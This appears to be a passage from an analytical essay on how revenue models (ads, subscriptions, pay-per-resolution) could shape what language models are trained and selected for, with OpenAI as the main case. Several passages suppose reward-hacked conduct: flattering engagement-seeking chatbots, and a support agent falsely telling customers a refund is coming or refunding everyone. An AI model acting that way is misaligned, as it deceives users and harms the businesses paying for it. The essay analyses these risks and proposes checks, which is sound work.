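Most of the reward signals OpenAI lists are judgements of the answer. The company also trains its models on examples of ideal answers, and it worked with more than 90 physicians on criteria for grading long conversations about health. In mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is right, and Jiang and colleagues note that training on such checks has markedly improved models' reasoning.

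Users' behaviour was the quickest source of feedback for recommenders, but a developer of language models can get thousands of judgements of code in minutes without asking users anything. For these tasks, even the metric view's premise about fast feedback supports output-directed training.

Judges can also rate an answer against the user's question, as Google's judges rate search results against a query. This works less well for a chatbot that plays a friend, because no reply is correct and the user's continued interest is the easiest thing to measure. If the precedent holds for any language-model products, it should hold first for companionship apps such as Chai's.

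Subscription revenue may also lead language-model products to take a different course. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company argues that its goals match its users' because people who get real help will want to subscribe for the long term.

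The argument is reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT to write a contract or fix a program. An extra hour of conversation uses OpenAI's computing power and brings in no more money from a subscriber who pays a fixed price. But in the same statement, OpenAI says it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful. People may also return out of habit, as with Kuaishou's recommender. OpenAI doesn't say that it trains its models on return visits, but they could still shape its models if it kept whichever version brought more people back in a launch test.

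### OpenAI's promises and what is known of its practice

In October 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads a "last resort" and said that they somewhat misalign a user's incentives with those of the company providing the service (Tubefilter, 2026). Fifteen months later, OpenAI announced that it would test ads.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out principles for showing ads in ChatGPT. Under these principles, OpenAI optimises answers for what is most helpful, ads don't influence them, and advertisers don't see conversations. The company states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI also says it will always offer a way to avoid ads and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

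Some of OpenAI's actions fit these principles. In a December 2025 memo, Altman told staff to delay advertising and other projects and focus on improving ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Ads began ten weeks later. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors when he wrote the memo, which shows only that the company thought a better product mattered more at that point, not that it would always choose quality over revenue.

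Anyone can check whether OpenAI keeps its promises to label ads and show them separately from answers, but it is much harder to check promises about what it rewards in training or which measurements it uses to decide on launches. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ads had no effect on measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, but it gives no figures and doesn't define the measures.

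The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how people could trust a model's accuracy if its developer trained it to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models this way, and none of the evidence here contradicts that. The more immediate question is whether the company now has a reason to start doing so.

OpenAI has some reason to want free users to ask more questions, because ads appear below answers and more questions create more places to show them. It lets free users turn ads off in return for fewer messages a day. At $25 per thousand impressions, a price some advertisers paid during the pilot, OpenAI would have to show someone 320 ads a month to earn the $8 it charges for Go, its cheapest subscription. Go subscribers also see ads, so OpenAI earns both subscription and ad revenue from them.

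According to OpenAI, by the end of August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users and ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, or only about a dollar per user. Losing a subscriber would cost far more than a few extra messages could earn, so OpenAI has a good reason to keep its promise for now. That could change if each user became worth much more to advertisers.

The wording also allows engagement objectives, because a company can avoid optimising for time spent and still choose the versions of its model that people return to most often. The promise about answers may not cover what a model says inside an ad. OpenAI expects that people will soon be able to ask an ad questions before they buy. A language model would presumably write the replies, and the advertiser would want them to sell its product. A shoe shop that already pays for conversions could log which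 replies came before a purchase, and a developer could use those logs to train the model to increase sales.

### Paying for each resolved case

Some vendors of customer-service software also charge by outcome. The buyer pays for each case the AI agent resolves and nothing when it fails. This seems fairer than charging for every message, but someone has to decide what counts as resolved.

Suppose the shoe shop pays $1 per resolved case, and 1,000 customers contact the agent in a week. Some confirm that it has solved their problem, some stop replying, and the rest ask for a person:

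| What the customer does | Cases | Actually solved by the agent | Billed if customers must confirm | Billed if silence counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms | 300 | 290 | 300 | 300 |
| Stops replying | 450 | 250 | 0 | 450 |
| Reaches a person | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 540 | 300 | 750 |

The agent solved 540 cases, but the shop pays for 300 under one definition and 750 under the other, which counts a customer's silence as a solved case. The vendor will prefer the second definition because many satisfied customers never write back. The shop will object that 200 of the silent customers gave up. If the vendor made the option to speak to a person harder to find and another 100 customers gave up, the bill under the second definition would rise to $850, even though the agent had solved no more cases.

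A vendor that charges per resolution and records the resolutions with its own software has a reason to count too many, whereas shops that paid for ads per sale had a reason to report too few sales.

The bill doesn't show how the vendor trained or selected the model. A vendor could charge per resolution and still train its agent only on replies graded by experienced staff. It could also keep whichever version resolved more cases in launch tests, or use resolutions as the reward in training. Jiang and colleagues suggest rewarding support agents for resolutions in training, along with satisfaction scores and response times. As with optimised ad pricing, a buyer who wants to know the objective has to ask how the vendor trains the model and decides which version to launch.

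If resolutions became the reward, the agent could learn what the chatbot learned in the booking scenario. A customer who is told that her refund is on its way may confirm that the problem is solved and leave, and the case would count as a resolution under either definition even if nobody had issued the refund. An agent that can grant refunds could instead learn to give one to everyone who complains, which would please customers at the shop's expense.

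The shop can protect itself better than the user of a feed can. It could refuse to pay when a customer writes again about the same problem within a month, and have its own staff read a random sample of cases. It could also send some customers straight to the help pages, to find out how many would have solved the problem without the agent. Those customers are like buyers who would have bought without seeing an ad. The shop pays the bill and hears the complaints, so it has a reason to run these checks. But eBay also paid for its own advertising, and it still needed an experiment to find the waste.

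### What would show the pattern repeating or breaking

The most direct evidence would come from launch decisions about chatbot versions that bring people back more often but give answers that trained graders find less accurate or more flattering. OpenAI has committed to blocking such launches. A published record of the launches it blocked, including the size of the usage gains it gave up, would show a departure from the course that recommender and ad-bidding systems took. If graders' objections rarely stopped a popular version, the developer would be choosing versions by usage, whatever its training rewarded.

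People outside the companies could compare accounts that show ads with paid accounts that don't, provided both use the same model. Each month they could send both accounts the same questions and ask graders, who wouldn't know which account an answer came from, to count flattery and needless invitations to continue. On the firm view, answers should get worse mainly in the accounts with ads, and the gap should grow with advertising revenue. On the metric view, answers should get worse in the paid accounts too, since a company can log renewals as easily as ads.

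Ad-text models would follow the course of ad bidding more closely if Meta or its rivals began rewarding them for purchases instead of clicks and stopped asking advertisers to approve each version. Ads that answer questions would be a particularly clear case, because the same company could write the replies, run the auction and record the sale. Training the model behind those replies on conversions would repeat what happened in ad bidding, but with a system that can make up its own claims.

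The best test of the metric view would be a company that sells only subscriptions to businesses, has kept good renewal records for years, and can afford expert graders. If it began training its models on renewals, or on a measure that predicts them, advertising revenue couldn't explain the change. If it kept training on graded answers and also based its launch decisions on the graders' judgments, then having renewal records would not have been enough to make it optimize for renewals.
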